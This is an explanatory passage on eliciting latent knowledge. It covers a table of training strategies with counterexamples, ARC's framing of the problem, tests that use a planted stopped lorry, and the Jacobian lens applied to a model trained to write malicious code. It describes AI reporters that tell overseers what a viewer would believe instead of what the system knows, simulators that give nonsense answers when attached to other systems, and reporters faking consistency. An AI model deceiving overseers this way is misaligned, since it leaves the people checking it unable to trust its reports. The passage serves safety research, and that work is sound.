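| Computing time | The translator can reuse work that the system has already done | Imitation may be cheap if the training questions are easy |
| Relying on results the system computes late | The simulator needs the finished video, which comes last | It may be clear early on that people will be fooled, before it is clear what will happen |
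| Working with many different systems | The simulator needs only the video, so it works with any system | The simulator could check which system it is attached to and give nonsense answers for all the others |
| Inconsistent answers to similar scenes | The simulator's answers change with what a viewer can see | A reporter could learn to make its answers look consistent |

ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It thought that limiting computing time was more promising than the earlier proposals, because a well-chosen set of difficult questions might give the translator a lasting advantage. ARC also set a very demanding standard, under which one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method.

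The stopped lorry is a much easier case. The tester who plants it is like the person who tampered with the camera, except that a lorry involves nothing that people can't understand. She correctly labels the scenes that a viewer would get wrong, so training would penalise a reporter that copied viewers. Hazards that nobody thinks to plant are still difficult, because their only labels come from people who watched the recording.

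EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says the most common approach in practice is some version of asking the model what it thinks. The Jacobian lens is another approach. It takes its directions from the model's own effect on its output and doesn't need anyone to label scenes as true or false. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model whose training disposed it to write malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens. This is promising for finding information that a model could report but doesn't. It doesn't solve Christiano and colleagues' hardest case, in which the system's concepts match no human words.

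A tester can check for consistency without solving the general problem. She runs the same scene twice, once with the lorry's lights on and once with them off. Suppose the car brakes both times, but not when the lane is empty, and the reporter mentions the lorry only when it is lit. The network must then have detected the unlit lorry, and the reporter has probably learned to describe what a person could see.
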